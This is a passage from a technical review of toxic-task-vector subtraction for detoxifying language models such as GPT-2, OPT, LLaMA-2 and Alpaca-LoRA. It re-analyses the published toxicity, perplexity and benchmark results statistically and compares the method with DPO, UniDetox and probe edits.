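| Further training on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0% | over 10 billion |

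The random vector had the same length as the toxic vector in every layer. It left the toxicity rate unchanged in Large and lowered it only slightly in the smaller models, from 4.3% to 4.2% in Medium and from 3.7% to 3.2% in Small. Detoxifying GPT-2 therefore depends on the direction in which the weights move, not just the distance.

Perplexity stayed at 16.4 with the random vector but rose to 16.9 with the toxic vector of the same length, so the slight loss of fluency might still explain part of the fall in toxicity. Scaling up the random vector until perplexity also reaches 16.9 would test this.

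The strongest alternative to subtraction is further training on non-toxic comments, here those from Civil Comments with a toxicity score below 0.2. It reduced toxicity by three-quarters as much as subtraction did. It also reduced fluency more, and its perplexity of 17.2 would have exceeded the limit set for subtraction. The difference in toxicity, however, is between 8 toxic texts and 18. If the two models were equally toxic, a split at least that uneven would still occur about once in 13 tries. Subtraction probably beats clean training on GPT-2 Large, but 1,000 samples are too few to be sure. A fairer comparison would also tune the amount of clean training, just as the team tuned λ.

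Gradient ascent reached a toxic generation rate of zero by destroying the model's ability to predict text. Its perplexity was over 10 billion, while assigning equal probability to each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a perplexity of only 50,257. The model therefore gave real text far less probability than uniform guessing would. The comparison isn't a fair test of gradient ascent, because the team ran it at full strength instead of in the scaled-back form that worked well on image tasks.

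### How much could be chance

With rates this low, a handful of texts can change the result. For two models with toxic generation rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n texts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

and z is the difference divided by SE. Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2. For GPT-2 Large, SE is √(0.048 × 0.952/1000 + 0.008 × 0.992/1000), or about 0.0073, so z is 0.040/0.0073 = 5.5.

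| Model | Fall in toxic generation rate | 95% range for the true fall | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 points | −0.3 to 2.7 | 1.55 |
| Medium | 2.5 points | 1.0 to 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Large | 4.0 points | 2.6 to 5.4 | 5.5 |

Toxicity clearly fell in Medium and Large. The drop in Small could be due to chance, since two equally toxic models would differ by that much about one time in eight. The data also can't distinguish the effect of Small's edit from that of its random vector, because the gap between 2.5% and 3.2% has a z of only 0.9. The edit may still have reduced toxicity in Small. If the true rates were 3.7% and 2.5%, a study would need about 3,300 texts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and generating that many with a model this small takes little compute.

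These ranges cover only random variation in sampling. They leave out variation between prompts, since all the texts begin the same way, and between training runs, since each model size had only one toxic vector. Even the z of 5.5 therefore applies to only one vector and one prompt. In the robot experiments described above, retraining a vector with identical settings changed the result greatly, but nobody has published a similar repeat for toxic vectors on GPT-2.

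### Whether larger models respond better

Ilharco and colleagues conclude that task vectors work better in larger models, as they had found with images. The toxic generation rate fell by 32% of its original value in Small, 58% in Medium and 83% in Large. Chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because the difference between the proportional falls in Small and Large has a z of about 3. The evidence for differences between neighbouring sizes is weaker, with a z of 2.0 between Medium and Large and 1.3 between Small and Medium.

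A better rival explanation is that the larger models received stronger edits. Perplexity rose by 0.4% in Small, 2.2% in Medium and 3.0% in Large, the same order as the falls in toxicity. Small's perplexity rose by only about a fifth of what the perplexity rule allowed, so a larger λ might have removed much more of its toxicity. It might also have ruined the model's fluency, since adding Small's toxic vector greatly raised its perplexity on Wikipedia. Separating the effect of size from that of edit strength would require comparing the three models at the same percentage rise in perplexity, or plotting toxicity against perplexity for each one over many values of λ.

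Subtraction barely worked on a fourth size, GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) used subtraction as a baseline for their own method. They trained the toxic model on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They then prompted the edited model with ToxiGen statements about the same topics and about disability, which the toxic training text did not cover. The toxicity columns give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, averaged over five runs.

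| GPT-2 XL | Groups in the toxic training text | Groups not in it | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 41% | 32.1% |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 52% | 38% | 29.9% |
| Trained on GPT-2 XL's own text | 48% | 35% | 32.2% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 40% | 25% | 31.4% |

A large effect would show up in this measure. If continuations were independent, a fall like the one in GPT-2 Large, from 4.8% to 0.8% per text, would cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 from 71% to 18%. The edit did slightly better when scored by the Perspective API than by Detoxify, with falls from 41% to 37% for the groups in the training text and from 26% to 23% for the others.

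A weak edit may again be part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues chose λ = 0.04 for GPT-2 XL, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.5 for a vector from full fine-tuning of GPT-2 Large. The XL toxic model had about 3.7 times as many training updates at the same learning rate, so its vector could be longer. But even if length grew in proportion to the number of updates, the XL edit would have moved each weight only about 30% as far as the Large edit.

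The tuning rule tightly limited the edit by capping the perplexity of the edited model's own output at 10% above the highest value that UniDetox produced. On the published test figures, the cap would be about 16.8, below the unedited model's 17.3. The chosen edit scored 17.6, so tuning must have used somewhat different figures.

A stronger edit might not have helped, however. The team tried values up to λ = 0.2 on several models and found that subtraction often raised perplexity considerably without reducing toxicity much. The kind of toxicity may matter more than the size of the model. Civil Comments vectors come from open abuse, and the Ilharco prompt encourages more of it, while most ToxiGen statements express prejudice without an abusive word. The XL result therefore can't refute the claim about size, but it does show that the sixfold reduction in GPT-2 Large doesn't necessarily carry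 over to a bigger GPT-2 with different toxic text and a different test.

The table also shows that training GPT-2 XL on 640 of its own texts, with no toxic model involved, reduced toxicity more than subtracting the toxic vector did. The model's unprompted writing is mostly harmless, like the non-toxic comments used with GPT-2 Large, and a little more training on harmless text reduces toxicity a lot.

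UniDetox uses the toxic model in a less direct way. It generates text that the original model finds much more likely than the toxic model does, and fine-tunes on that. A text x gets the score

s(x) = log p(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p(x)

where p and p_toxic are the probabilities that the two models give it. The approximation holds when τ is small. A high score then means that one training step on x would move the weights roughly in the direction of −τ, the direction in which subtraction moves them. Yet UniDetox removed far more toxicity. It also made the text less varied, so its lead wasn't free, but it suggests that many small steps, each computed afresh from the current weights, can go further than one long step in a straight line.

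The subtraction lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.2 points, although the perplexity of its output rose by only 2%. That drop is 30% of what the model had scored above the 25% expected from guessing.

Later work has concentrated on the training text. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a language model to rewrite hateful sentences into harmless ones with similar meaning, then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the results. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 42% to 18%. They compared their method with UniDetox but not with subtraction, and their unedited model had a different starting level of toxicity, so the two studies' figures can't be compared directly.

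### Full weights against adapters

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 Large experiment in 2023 with the same prompt and number of texts, and added two kinds of adapter.

| Toxic vector from | Toxic generation rate | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8% | 0.10 | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 0.04 | 16.94 |
| (IA)³ | 0.9% | 0.03 | 16.92 |
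| LoRA | 0.1% | 0.01 | 16.67 |

With full fine-tuning, 2.0% of texts were still toxic after subtraction here, compared with 0.8% in the original study, although the training recipe was the same. The two studies measured toxicity slightly differently. Both scored the same public, unedited GPT-2 Large, but one got an average toxicity score of 0.06 and the other 0.10. With 1,000 texts in each study, that gap is about three standard errors even if the scores have the maximum possible variance.

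The teams may have sampled text differently or used different versions of Detoxify. Zhang and colleagues drew each token from the 50 most likely ones, and a different cutoff would allow more or fewer rare words. Either difference would shift the toxicity rates of both the original and edited models, so it is better to compare each edited model with its own original. Measured this way, toxicity fell by 83% in the first study and 66% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance (z = 1.6). The second experiment is best read as a successful replication, though the size of the reduction is less certain than either percentage suggests.

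The printed samples are another reason not to rely on the exact rates. One continuation from the toxic LoRA model rejects the choice between progressives and conservatives and declares the writer a free person. Detoxify scored it at 0.96, although it contains no insult as printed. A single example can't establish an error rate, but mistakes like this would inflate the measured toxicity of any model that writes about politics, and an edit that steered the model away from politics would then appear to reduce toxicity.

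The LoRA model produced 1 toxic text against 20 for full fine-tuning, a gap that would almost never arise by chance if the two edited models were equally toxic. The advantage of (IA)³ is less certain. It produced 9 toxic texts, and equally toxic models would show a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The LoRA rate is also imprecise, since one toxic text in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

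The reason for the adapters' lead is harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapters modify far fewer parameters, and so are less likely to disturb unrelated abilities. Their results only partly support this. (IA)³ trains the fewest parameters, but LoRA achieved lower toxicity and perplexity. Both adapters had also raised perplexity in the toxic models, before subtraction, while full fine-tuning had barely changed it.

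LoRA also changes more of the model than its parameter count suggests. It trains 1.5 million parameters, but adding the product of B and A changes every entry of the query and value matrices. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, each with two such 1,280 by 1,280 matrices, so the edit alters about 118 million weights, or 15% of the model.

The perplexities point to another difference. Fitting the slope-and-curvature formula to the added and subtracted versions of each vector gives these estimates of how much the loss on Wikipedia text rises when a developer subtracts λ times the vector:

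| Toxic vector from | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.040λ + 0.041λ² |
| (IA)³ | 0.010λ + 0.063λ² |
| LoRA | −0.010λ + 0.024λ² |

These figures are rough, but the signs of the slopes are suggestive. Subtracting even a little of the fully fine-tuned vector makes ordinary text harder to predict, and at λ = 0.5 the slope accounts for about two-thirds of the damage. We would expect this if training on toxic comments also taught the model something useful about English in general, which the subtraction then removed. The LoRA vector's slope has the opposite sign, so subtracting a little of it should make ordinary text slightly easier to predict. This allows a much larger λ before perplexity worsens.

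It is unknown whether LoRA produces such a vector because of the method itself or because of how the team trained it. Besides the extra epochs, larger batches and higher learning rate already described, the LoRA run used dropout. It also trained only the query and value matrices, so LoRA's success might be due to which weights were changed and not to the low rank of the change.

Further experiments could test why LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large. Fully fine-tuning only the query and value matrices would show how much it matters which weights are changed. Training both methods over a range of learning rates and lengths, then comparing the best vector from each at equal perplexity, would show how much the settings matter. Repeating each method with several random seeds would show whether LoRA still does better when retrained. Until someone runs these experiments, LoRA is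 the sensible first choice for GPT-2 Large because it gave the best published result and takes few computing resources, but that result doesn't establish that adapters make better toxic vectors in general.

### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Ilharco and colleagues also used RealToxicityPrompts, because a single mildly provocative prompt is a narrow test. They sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, scored them with the Perspective API and recorded the expected maximum toxicity for a range of scaling coefficients. Subtracting more of the toxic vector lowered expected maximum toxicity substantially, with little change in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Because this test used thousands of prompts and a second classifier, the effect is unlikely to be peculiar to one prompt or to Detoxify.

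Subtraction also reduced toxicity on a set of challenging prompts, but Ilharco and colleagues say there was still considerable room for improvement.

Abusive prompts are probably difficult because subtraction works less well on behaviour a model already shows strongly. The original GPT-2 is already likely to continue an abusive opening with more abuse, so training on toxic text changes its response less, and subtracting the weight changes has less effect.

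The measure is also strict, because it records the most toxic of 25 texts. A user who samples repeatedly or deliberately writes abusive prompts will therefore see much more toxicity than the headline figure.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a different kind of subtraction on the dataset's "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts. The team identified directions in GPT-2's internal activations that correspond to toxic words and subtracted them during generation, scaling each one to keep perplexity close to the unedited model's. This also reduced toxicity. Comparing the two methods on these prompts at equal perplexity would show whether the toxicity that remains after weight subtraction is hard to remove by any method or only by weight subtraction.

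## Larger base models: LLaMA-2-7B and others of its size

LLaMA-2-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, has nearly nine times as many weights as GPT-2 Large. Wang, Yue and colleagues subtracted a toxic vector from it as a baseline for their own probe method. This cut the model's toxicity by two-thirds on the challenge prompts of RealToxicityPrompts but barely changed it on ToxiGen. The model also lost about an eighth of its average score on tests of general ability.

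| LLaMA-2-7B | Original | Toxic vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Toxicity, ToxiGen | 79.1% | 73.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| BBH (hard reasoning) | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| TydiQA (reading in several languages) | 48.1 | 43.4 |
| Average of the four tests | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.10 | 7.69 |

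The team made the vector by training a rank-128 LoRA adapter on a Jigsaw dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with a learning rate of 3e-4 and a batch size of 16. They compared different numbers of training epochs, but their description of the baseline gives no value of λ. The results therefore cover only one value of λ, and nobody has published how they change at other values.

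That edit is strong by the standards of the GPT-2 experiments. It raised perplexity by 1.59, about three times the perplexity rule's limit. A smaller λ might have kept most of the reduction in toxicity with less loss of reasoning ability, but we can't tell from the published figures.

The model's BBH score fell by 23%, and its margin above guessing on MMLU also fell by 23%. Its GSM8K score held steady, but it had little room to fall because the original model already failed 85% of the questions.

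### Why ToxiGen barely moved

The two benchmarks involve different tasks. In the examples that Wang, Yue and colleagues print, a ToxiGen prompt lists five or six hateful statements about one group, and the model writes the next line. Most of the statements contain no swearwords. To avoid a toxic answer, the model has to break the prompt's pattern, even though much of what a base model learns is to continue patterns.

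Many RealToxicityPrompts examples are easier to continue without toxicity. One ends with "pain-in-the", which the original LLaMA-2 completes with the vulgar word. After a fairly strong version of the team's own probe edit, the model writes "neck" instead. Changing one word is enough to avoid toxicity here, and a vector learned from insults and swearing should be good at such changes.

An ablation of the probe method supports this reading. The team replaced the probe with random noise and added it to the same rows of the weights. Toxicity fell from 51.4% to 41.2% on RealToxicityPrompts and from 79.1% to 76.9% on ToxiGen. An edit that contains no information about toxicity can therefore produce about ten points of improvement on RealToxicityPrompts. Ilharco and colleagues checked for this on GPT-2 by subtracting a random vector of the same length as the toxic one. Without the same control on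 LLaMA-2-7B, it is unclear how much of the 34-point fall is specific to the toxic vector.

Other methods show the same gap between the benchmarks. Preference training removed 83% of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and 13% on ToxiGen, while subtraction removed 66% and 8%. The weak ToxiGen result is therefore partly due to the test and the training data, and is a poor reason to criticize subtraction in particular.

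### Preference training and the probe edit

Preference training here is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one in each pair. Contrastive decoding learns a toxic prefix for the model and subtracts the prefix's influence during generation.

| Method on LLaMA-2-7B | RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen | Average ability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
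| None | 51.4% | 79.1% | 35.9 | 6.10 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 17.3% | 73.1% | 31.5 | 7.69 |
| Training on non-toxic comments | 34.4% | 86.7% | 22.9 | 10.5 |
| DPO | 8.5% | 68.7% | 35.6 | 6.67 |
| Contrastive decoding | 14.6% | 73.5% | 35.6 | 6.16 |
| Probe edit | 5.2% | 39.9% | 34.9 | 6.53 |

DPO beat subtraction on both toxicity tests and kept almost all of the model's ability. However, it needs pairs of better and worse responses, while subtraction needs only toxic text. On this evidence, a developer who has suitable pairs has little reason to prefer subtraction.

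Training on non-toxic comments worked fairly well on GPT-2 Large, second only to subtraction, but did badly here. Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute this to mislabeled comments. Among those marked non-toxic, they found one calling other editors idiots and another asking "How would you kill yourself?". Subtraction avoids this problem because it learns only from comments marked toxic. But bad labels don't obviously explain why average ability fell by a third, so the training may also have been too aggressive.

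The probe edit had the best toxicity scores. It changes 16,384 rows, which hold about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model. These are the rows that point most nearly opposite to the toxic probe, so their neurons tend to stay off when the model processes toxic text. Adding the probe's direction to the rows makes the neurons more likely to switch on for such text, which shifts the output away from toxicity. Some of the edit's success on ToxiGen comes from changing the subject. After a list of statements about Chinese people, the edited model writes that "we will be in china in 10 minutes", which is harmless but a poor continuation.

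The team lists 38.1 GB of memory and 6.9 hours on one A100 graphics processor for methods that fine-tune the model, compared with 29.6 GB and half an hour for the probe edit. The size of the time saving is uncertain, because the team also describes the probe edit as 4.8 times faster than standard fine-tuning, while the listed times would make it nearly 14 times faster. Subtraction saves no memory or time over ordinary fine-tuning, because making the toxic vector requires ordinary fine-tuning.

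### Do plain toxic vectors fail?

Damirchi and colleagues say that plain task vectors do not reduce toxicity effectively. They support this with the same row of figures, which they credit to Wang, Yue and colleagues, so the two papers provide only one measurement of plain subtraction on these benchmarks.

The claim is wrong in general, since toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell by 66%, but it is fair for ToxiGen. The paper's fuller claim is that plain subtraction can't remove toxicity without harming control tasks. The drop in BBH is some evidence for that, but it comes from a single strong edit, and a gentler one might have had a different effect.

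Their remedy, described above, is to subtract only the part of the toxic vector that unrelated training doesn't share. Toxicity fell to 5.9% on RealToxicityPrompts and 32.1% on ToxiGen. Average ability was 34.2 with one toxic vector and 34.7 with the other, close to the original 35.9. (The abstract describes the ToxiGen result as a 47% reduction. It is a fall of 47 percentage points, or 59% of the original toxicity.)

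These scores are good, but they don't show that removing the shared part caused them. Damirchi and colleagues trained their own vectors on ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, while the baseline vector came from Wikipedia comments. Their adapter also had twice the rank and covered every linear layer. A vector trained on ToxiGen might well do better on ToxiGen without further processing. A simple test would be to subtract the same two vectors whole, over a range of λ, and compare the results, but this experiment is missing.

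### A cleaner test on OPT

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Ethos*, come closer to that experiment, but on smaller models. They worked with OPT, a family of base models from Meta, and compared several edits that used the same toxic vector and λ. The toxic text consisted of comments from the Civil Comments dataset with toxicity scores above 0.8. They generated 200 texts from each model with the prompt that Ilharco and colleagues used on GPT-2, and counted the texts that Detoxify scored above 0.8.

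| Edit of OPT-1.3B | Toxic generation rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 12.52 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 1.0% | 16.65 |
| Non-toxic vector added, toxic vector subtracted | 1.0% | 12.68 |
| The same, with the toxic vector filtered | 0.0% | 12.59 |
| Toxic vector filtered, no non-toxic vector | 1.5% | 16.60 |

Subtracting only the toxic weight changes nearly eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity by 33%. Also adding a non-toxic vector, learned by training another copy of the model on an equal number of harmless comments, brought perplexity almost back to normal at the same toxicity rate.

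There is a natural explanation. Toxic and harmless comments share a style, a set of subjects and a good deal of ordinary English. If the toxic vector is roughly

τ = τ_shared + τ_abuse

and the non-toxic vector is roughly τ_shared, adding the second while subtracting the first leaves the shared part alone and removes the abuse. This is the same idea as Damirchi and colleagues' remedy, with one matched vector doing the work of a whole pool of unrelated ones.

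The filter, the more elaborate part of *Ethos*, rewrites the toxic vector in terms of the model's principal directions, found by singular value decomposition, and keeps only the large entries. On this evidence, it contributes very little. Without the non-toxic vector, perplexity with filtering was 16.60, almost the same as with plain subtraction. With that vector, filtering produced 2 fewer toxic texts in 200 and lowered perplexity by less than 1%.

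Training on toxic comments slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia text in all three sizes of OPT tested, for example from 12.52 to 12.42 in OPT-1.3B. Some of what the toxic vector contains is therefore useful for ordinary prose, so subtracting it harms the model from the start. In GPT-2 Large, LoRA training on toxic comments worsened perplexity, which may be why subtraction harmed that model so little.

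In *Ethos*, the toxic adapters were trained for only 96 updates of 64 comments each, compared with roughly 3,400 updates for the LoRA adapter on GPT-2 Large. The 96 updates were enough to raise OPT-1.3B's toxic generation rate to 52% and produce a vector that worked, so a developer could reasonably start with a run of about this length.

### Three sizes of OPT

Gao and colleagues used the same adapter rank, learning rate and toxic dataset for each size:

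| Model | Original | Toxic model | Edited | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 24.5% | 32.0% | 7.5% | 9% |
| OPT-350M | 18.5% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 15.5% | 52.0% | 1.0% | 33% |

Subtraction removed 69% of the toxicity in the smallest model, 78% in the middle one and 94% in the largest. This looks like the trend in GPT-2 and has the same weakness, because the largest model also had the largest rise in perplexity. Gao and colleagues found that perplexity in OPT-1.3B rose sharply once λ went above 0.5, so the model's fluency depended heavily on the exact value of λ.

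The fairest comparison is between OPT-125M and OPT-350M, whose perplexity rose by the same percentage. OPT-125M's toxic texts fell from 49 to 15, and OPT-350M's fell from 37 to 8. The difference between these proportional falls is small and could easily be chance (z = 0.7). With 200 texts per model, even the difference between the smallest and largest models is only borderline significant (z = 2.0).

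### Three families at about seven billion weights

Lu and colleagues tested subtraction on three larger models, OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B (from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi). They used the same hate speech, training settings and ToxiGen prompts as with GPT-2 XL. The toxicity columns give the chance that the Perspective API flags at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt, first for prompts about groups that the toxic training text covered, then for prompts about disabled people, whom it did not cover. Perplexity is measured with LLaMA-2-7B on the models' own output.

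| Model | λ | Groups covered | Groups not covered | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 41% → 37% | 26% → 23% | 17.3 → 17.6 | 32.1 → 29.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.14 | 68% → 44% | 67% → 40% | 17.3 → 25.9 | 34.4 → 30.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.09 | 44% → 37% | 35% → 22% | 10.7 → 32.7 | 39.3 → 29.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.04 | 42% → 42% | 27% → 27% | 8.6 → 9.4 | 41.7 → 41.0 |

The edit made OPT much less toxic but also much less fluent. It reduced Falcon's toxicity less and did far more damage, tripling perplexity and removing two-thirds of the model's MMLU score above guessing. It had almost no effect on LLaMA-2-7B, good or bad. Toxicity measured with Detoxify gives the same ranking for the groups covered. It fell from 78% to 58% for OPT and from 60% to 52% for Falcon, and stayed at 58% for LLaMA-2.

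The strength of these edits varied widely. The team again based each model's perplexity cap on UniDetox's results for that model. The published figures imply a cap of about 9.9 for LLaMA-2-7B and 34.8 for Falcon. Falcon's is high because one version of UniDetox tripled its perplexity. The cap for OPT would be about 18.2, which the chosen edit clearly exceeds. LLaMA-2-7B therefore received a much weaker edit than Falcon, so the table doesn't show which model responds better for the same increase in perplexity.

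However, the small weight edit left some toxicity that the same toxic models can help remove when used differently. Lu and colleagues also tested a version of DExperts that has no expert model. It applies the logit formula that weight subtraction approximates, with a coefficient β in place of λ.

| Model | Subtraction: λ | Toxicity | Perplexity | DExperts: β | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
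| OPT-6.7B | 0.14 | 44% | 25.9 | 1.8 | 44% | 28.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.09 | 37% | 32.7 | 1.5 | 11% | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.04 | 42% | 9.4 | 1.5 | 26% | 9.9 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, DExperts lowered toxicity from 42% to 26% with only slightly worse perplexity than subtraction. On Falcon, DExperts beat subtraction on both toxicity and perplexity, and MMLU stayed at 37.9 instead of dropping to 29.9. The toxic models had evidently learned something that could be used against toxicity, but changing the weights failed to achieve the same result.

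DExperts remained usable at β = 1.5 on LLaMA-2-7B, while the team chose λ = 0.04 for subtraction after a search, a coefficient nearly forty times smaller. The straight-line approximation seems to fail at very small coefficients for these vectors. This is the most direct evidence against the approximation in a language model, although it comes from one training recipe.

UniDetox was the best of the methods tested on LLaMA-2-7B, where its stronger setting lowered toxicity from 42% to 14%. It used text that the team had generated once from GPT-2 XL, and needed no toxic version of LLaMA-2. Fine-tuning toxic copies of all four models took about 23.5 hours on one A100, compared with 2.5 hours for the one toxic GPT-2 XL that UniDetox needed. But UniDetox also lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 41.7 to 36.3, which erased about a third of its margin over random guessing.

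### Using one model's λ on another

Lu and colleagues report what happens when a λ chosen for one model is used on the others. They took λ = 0.14, the value tuned for OPT-6.7B:

| Model | Original perplexity | Perplexity at λ = 0.14 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 17.3 | 25.8 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.6 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.7 | 275.5 | 26 |

The same setting degrades OPT but ruins the other two models. All three are nearly the same size and had the same toxic training, so neither size nor that training explains the difference. Perhaps the same learning rate changed some models' weights more, relative to the size of those weights, or perhaps some models are more fragile along the toxic direction. Reporting the size of each edit relative to the original weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

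λ values also don't transfer between vectors for the same model. On LLaMA-2-7B, Lu and colleagues chose 0.04, less than a hundredth of the values that Damirchi and colleagues discuss for their reduced vector. A published λ is therefore useless as a starting point without its vector.

### What is known about size

In the UniDetox experiment, three models of about seven billion weights behaved differently, which suggests that size is not the main influence. Results for a single model vary just as widely. The measured fall in LLaMA-2-7B's toxicity is 66%, 8% or zero, depending on the toxic text, the test prompts and the strength of the edit. Only a very large effect of size would be visible amid that much variation, and none of these studies was designed to isolate it.

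The best evidence that size helps is still the trend across GPT-2 models, and there is a similar trend among the smaller OPT models. In both families, the models with the largest drops in toxicity also had the largest percentage increases in perplexity. The OPT-6.7B result can't be added to the trend because it used a different toxic dataset and a harder test.

Starting toxicity doesn't explain all the results either. LLaMA-2-7B's ToxiGen score, which started at 79% and hardly moved, fits the argument that subtraction works less well on behaviour a model already shows strongly. But OPT-6.7B was the most toxic of the four models that Lu and colleagues tested, and subtraction lowered its toxicity the most, though with a larger λ than for the others.

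Subtraction can remove most of the overt toxicity from a seven-billion-parameter base model, but the only edit known to have done this with a plain vector also hurt the model's reasoning. Plain subtraction did little to reduce implied hate in two separate studies of LLaMA-2-7B. Damirchi and colleagues' ToxiGen score suggests that better-matched toxic text or a cleaner vector could reduce it more, but doesn't show which of the two would help.

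For larger models, the only evidence is indirect. Wang, Yue and colleagues tried their probe edit, but not subtraction, on LLaMA-2-70B. Toxicity fell from 43.5% to 11.8% on RealToxicityPrompts, but only from 84.2% to 67.7% on ToxiGen, where the same method had reduced it much more on the 7B model. One result with a different method can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models are easier to detoxify.

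All the base models in these subtraction experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work on Llama 3, Qwen3 and other newer families. Qwen3 would suit a proper test because its developers released base models in several sizes. The test should use the same toxic text and prompts throughout and adjust λ until each model's perplexity has risen by the same percentage. Adding a non-toxic vector to half of the edits would take little extra work and would show whether the gain in OPT-1.3B also occurs in larger models.

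## Models already tuned to follow instructions

An instruction-tuned model rarely writes toxic text unless a request invites it, so a detoxifying edit has less toxicity to remove and its effect is harder to measure. The edit can also weaken the model's tendency to answer requests, which a base model lacks.

That danger depends largely on the training text. An instruction-tuned model trained on toxic comments from a news site learns to write abuse, but it also learns to write comments instead of answers, and the toxic vector contains both changes. Subtracting the vector pushes the model's tendency to answer beyond where any training took it, which may distort or destroy that tendency.

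Training the adapter on toxic replies to instructions avoids this change of format, but it works best if the model can already answer requests. A toxic adapter trained from scratch on a base model has to learn to answer requests as well as to produce abuse, and subtracting it removes some of both abilities.

### How toxic these models are to begin with

In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared four base models with the instruction-tuned versions that Meta and Google released. They gave each model 2,400 prompts: 1,000 chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 severely toxic prompts from the same dataset, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion.

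Instruction tuning lowered the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 6.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 7.8% to 4.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 5.0% to 1.1% in Gemma-2B and from 6.6% to 0.6% in Gemma-2-2B. These rates aren't comparable with the GPT-2 figures because the classifier detected only abuse aimed at groups, and each model generated only its most likely continuation.

The improvement was uneven. In Llama-2-7B, toxic continuations of the 100 prompts about gender rose from 7 to 15. The increase could be due to chance (z = 1.8), but the total can fall even when the count for one subject rises.

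On the random prompts alone, the instruction-tuned models wrote toxic text between 0.2% and 2.8% of the time. At a rate of 0.2%, a study would need about 23,500 texts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that an edit had halved the toxicity. Testing with provocative requests needs far fewer texts, but it gives little information about how the model behaves in everyday use.

### The Alpaca-LoRA experiment

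Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of toxic-vector subtraction on an instruction-tuned model in 2023. They used Alpaca-LoRA, which is Meta's base model LLaMA with a LoRA adapter trained on instructions.

The team needed toxic replies to instructions, but Civil Comments contains only comments, so they had language models write an instruction that might have produced each comment. GPT-4 wrote 103 examples, which the team checked by hand. ChatGPT wrote the rest, with five random examples in each prompt. In one pair, a civil instruction asks what criticism is being made of the person who hired consultants, and the comment calls someone a jackass for spending money on them. ChatGPT sometimes refused to process a comment, and after the team filtered out those refusals, 26,792 pairs remained.

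Training on the toxic data started from the existing Alpaca-LoRA adapter and ran for 1,200 updates of 128 examples each, or nearly six passes through the data. The team then scaled the resulting change in the adapter by λ = 0.4 and subtracted it, probably from each low-rank factor separately rather than from their product. Because the adapter could already follow instructions, little of the toxic training was needed to teach that skill again.

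For the test, GPT-4 wrote instructions to fit comments from a separate part of Civil Comments. The team picked 100 toxic instructions and 100 normal ones, and each model answered all 200.

| | Toxic instructions: original | Toxic instructions: edited | Normal instructions: original | Normal instructions: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic outputs | 20% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average toxicity score | 0.321 | 0.158 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
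| Helpfulness, scored by GPT-4 (1 to 10) | 6.85 | 7.13 | 7.87 | 7.63 |
| Human judges preferred this model | 24% | 36% | 31% | 27% |

The human judges called the remaining comparisons ties, 40% of them for toxic instructions and 42% for normal ones.

The fall from 20 toxic outputs to 6 is probably real (z = 3.0), but with 100 instructions, the true fall could be anywhere from about 5 to 23 percentage points. The zeros on normal instructions don't rule out a low rate of toxic replies, since a model that wrote them 3% of the time would still produce none in 100 about one time in twenty.

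An instruction counted as "toxic" if its own toxicity score exceeded 0.01 on a scale that runs to 1, which is a low threshold. The group includes a request to insult someone on the internet, but also a request to describe people who express foolish opinions and a question from someone who wonders if it is pathetic to struggle with several accounts. The experiment therefore mostly tested mild provocation, and a user determined to get toxic replies would probably get them more than 6% of the time.

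The evidence is too weak to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the edit doesn't sacrifice performance on normal instructions. The average score GPT-4 gave for normal instructions fell by 0.24, almost as much as its score for toxic ones rose. Human raters preferred the original model on normal instructions by 31 to 27, which is compatible with no loss but also with the original winning by as many as 19 points. Even the edited model's lead on toxic instructions, 36 to 24, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The experiment included no tests of mathematics or general knowledge, where base models lost ability after subtraction.

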